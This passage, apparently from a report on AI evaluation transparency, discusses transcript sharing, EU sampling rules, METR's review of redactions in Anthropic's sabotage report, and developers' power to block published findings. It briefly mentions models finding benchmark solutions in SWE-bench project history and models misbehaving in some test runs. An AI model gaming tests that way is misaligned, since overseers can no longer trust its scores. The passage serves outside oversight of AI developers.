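Evaluators can also publish transcripts for some tasks. CAISI suggests choosing a representative subset, which keeps the rest of the test secret. After people discovered that models could find solutions in the project history on SWE-bench, they used the public logs to check how much this had affected earlier scores. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. If evaluators can't share any transcripts, CAISI recommends describing the test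 configuration and how they reviewed the runs.

The EU code requires developers to provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, five random transcripts will contain no misconduct 59% of the time. If the developer draws the five only from the runs it analysed, a reviewer can't learn anything from them about the runs it excluded. Five transcripts drawn from all 1,262 runs in the example above would still include no excluded runs about 31% of the time. An outside reviewer could avoid this by using a complete list of launched runs to sample the excluded and analysed groups separately.

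Reviewers with full access can also judge whether secrecy is justified. METR compared the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, considering the scope of the redactions, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. Four of the five redactions were labelled as protecting intellectual property. One of those four contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that disclosing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the additional information it shared privately, including the failed scans.

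### METR's publication terms

Giving outside reviewers full access helps the public only if the reviewers can publish what they find. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR says their review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone.

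OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR could freely publish only the parts based on public information. METR disclosed these terms and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also defended the arrangement as a step forward, arguing that developers share more technical detail when they know it will stay confidential.

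Anthropic had broader formal power over METR's review of its sabotage report, because it could veto publication as well as redact sensitive information. In practice, METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and said that the missing information did not affect any major conclusion. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so the public could have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to limit developers to redactions.

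Neither company appears to have suppressed a conclusion in these two cases, but a right to block publication can bias the public record even if companies use it only occasionally. Suppose outside evaluators reach unfavourable conclusions in half of their reviews, and developers block four-fifths of those. Five in six published reviews would then be favourable. Blocking whole reviews biases the public record in the same way that excluding unsafe runs biases an evaluation's results.

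Under the EU code, a signatory's disclosure procedure can't let it delay or block outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. That rule is part of the requirements for monitoring models already on the market, so it doesn't clearly cover contracts for testing before release. Some evaluators try to secure their own independence. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, published a report on GPT-5.5 separately from OpenAI and plans to do the same for other models when it considers this necessary for transparency.
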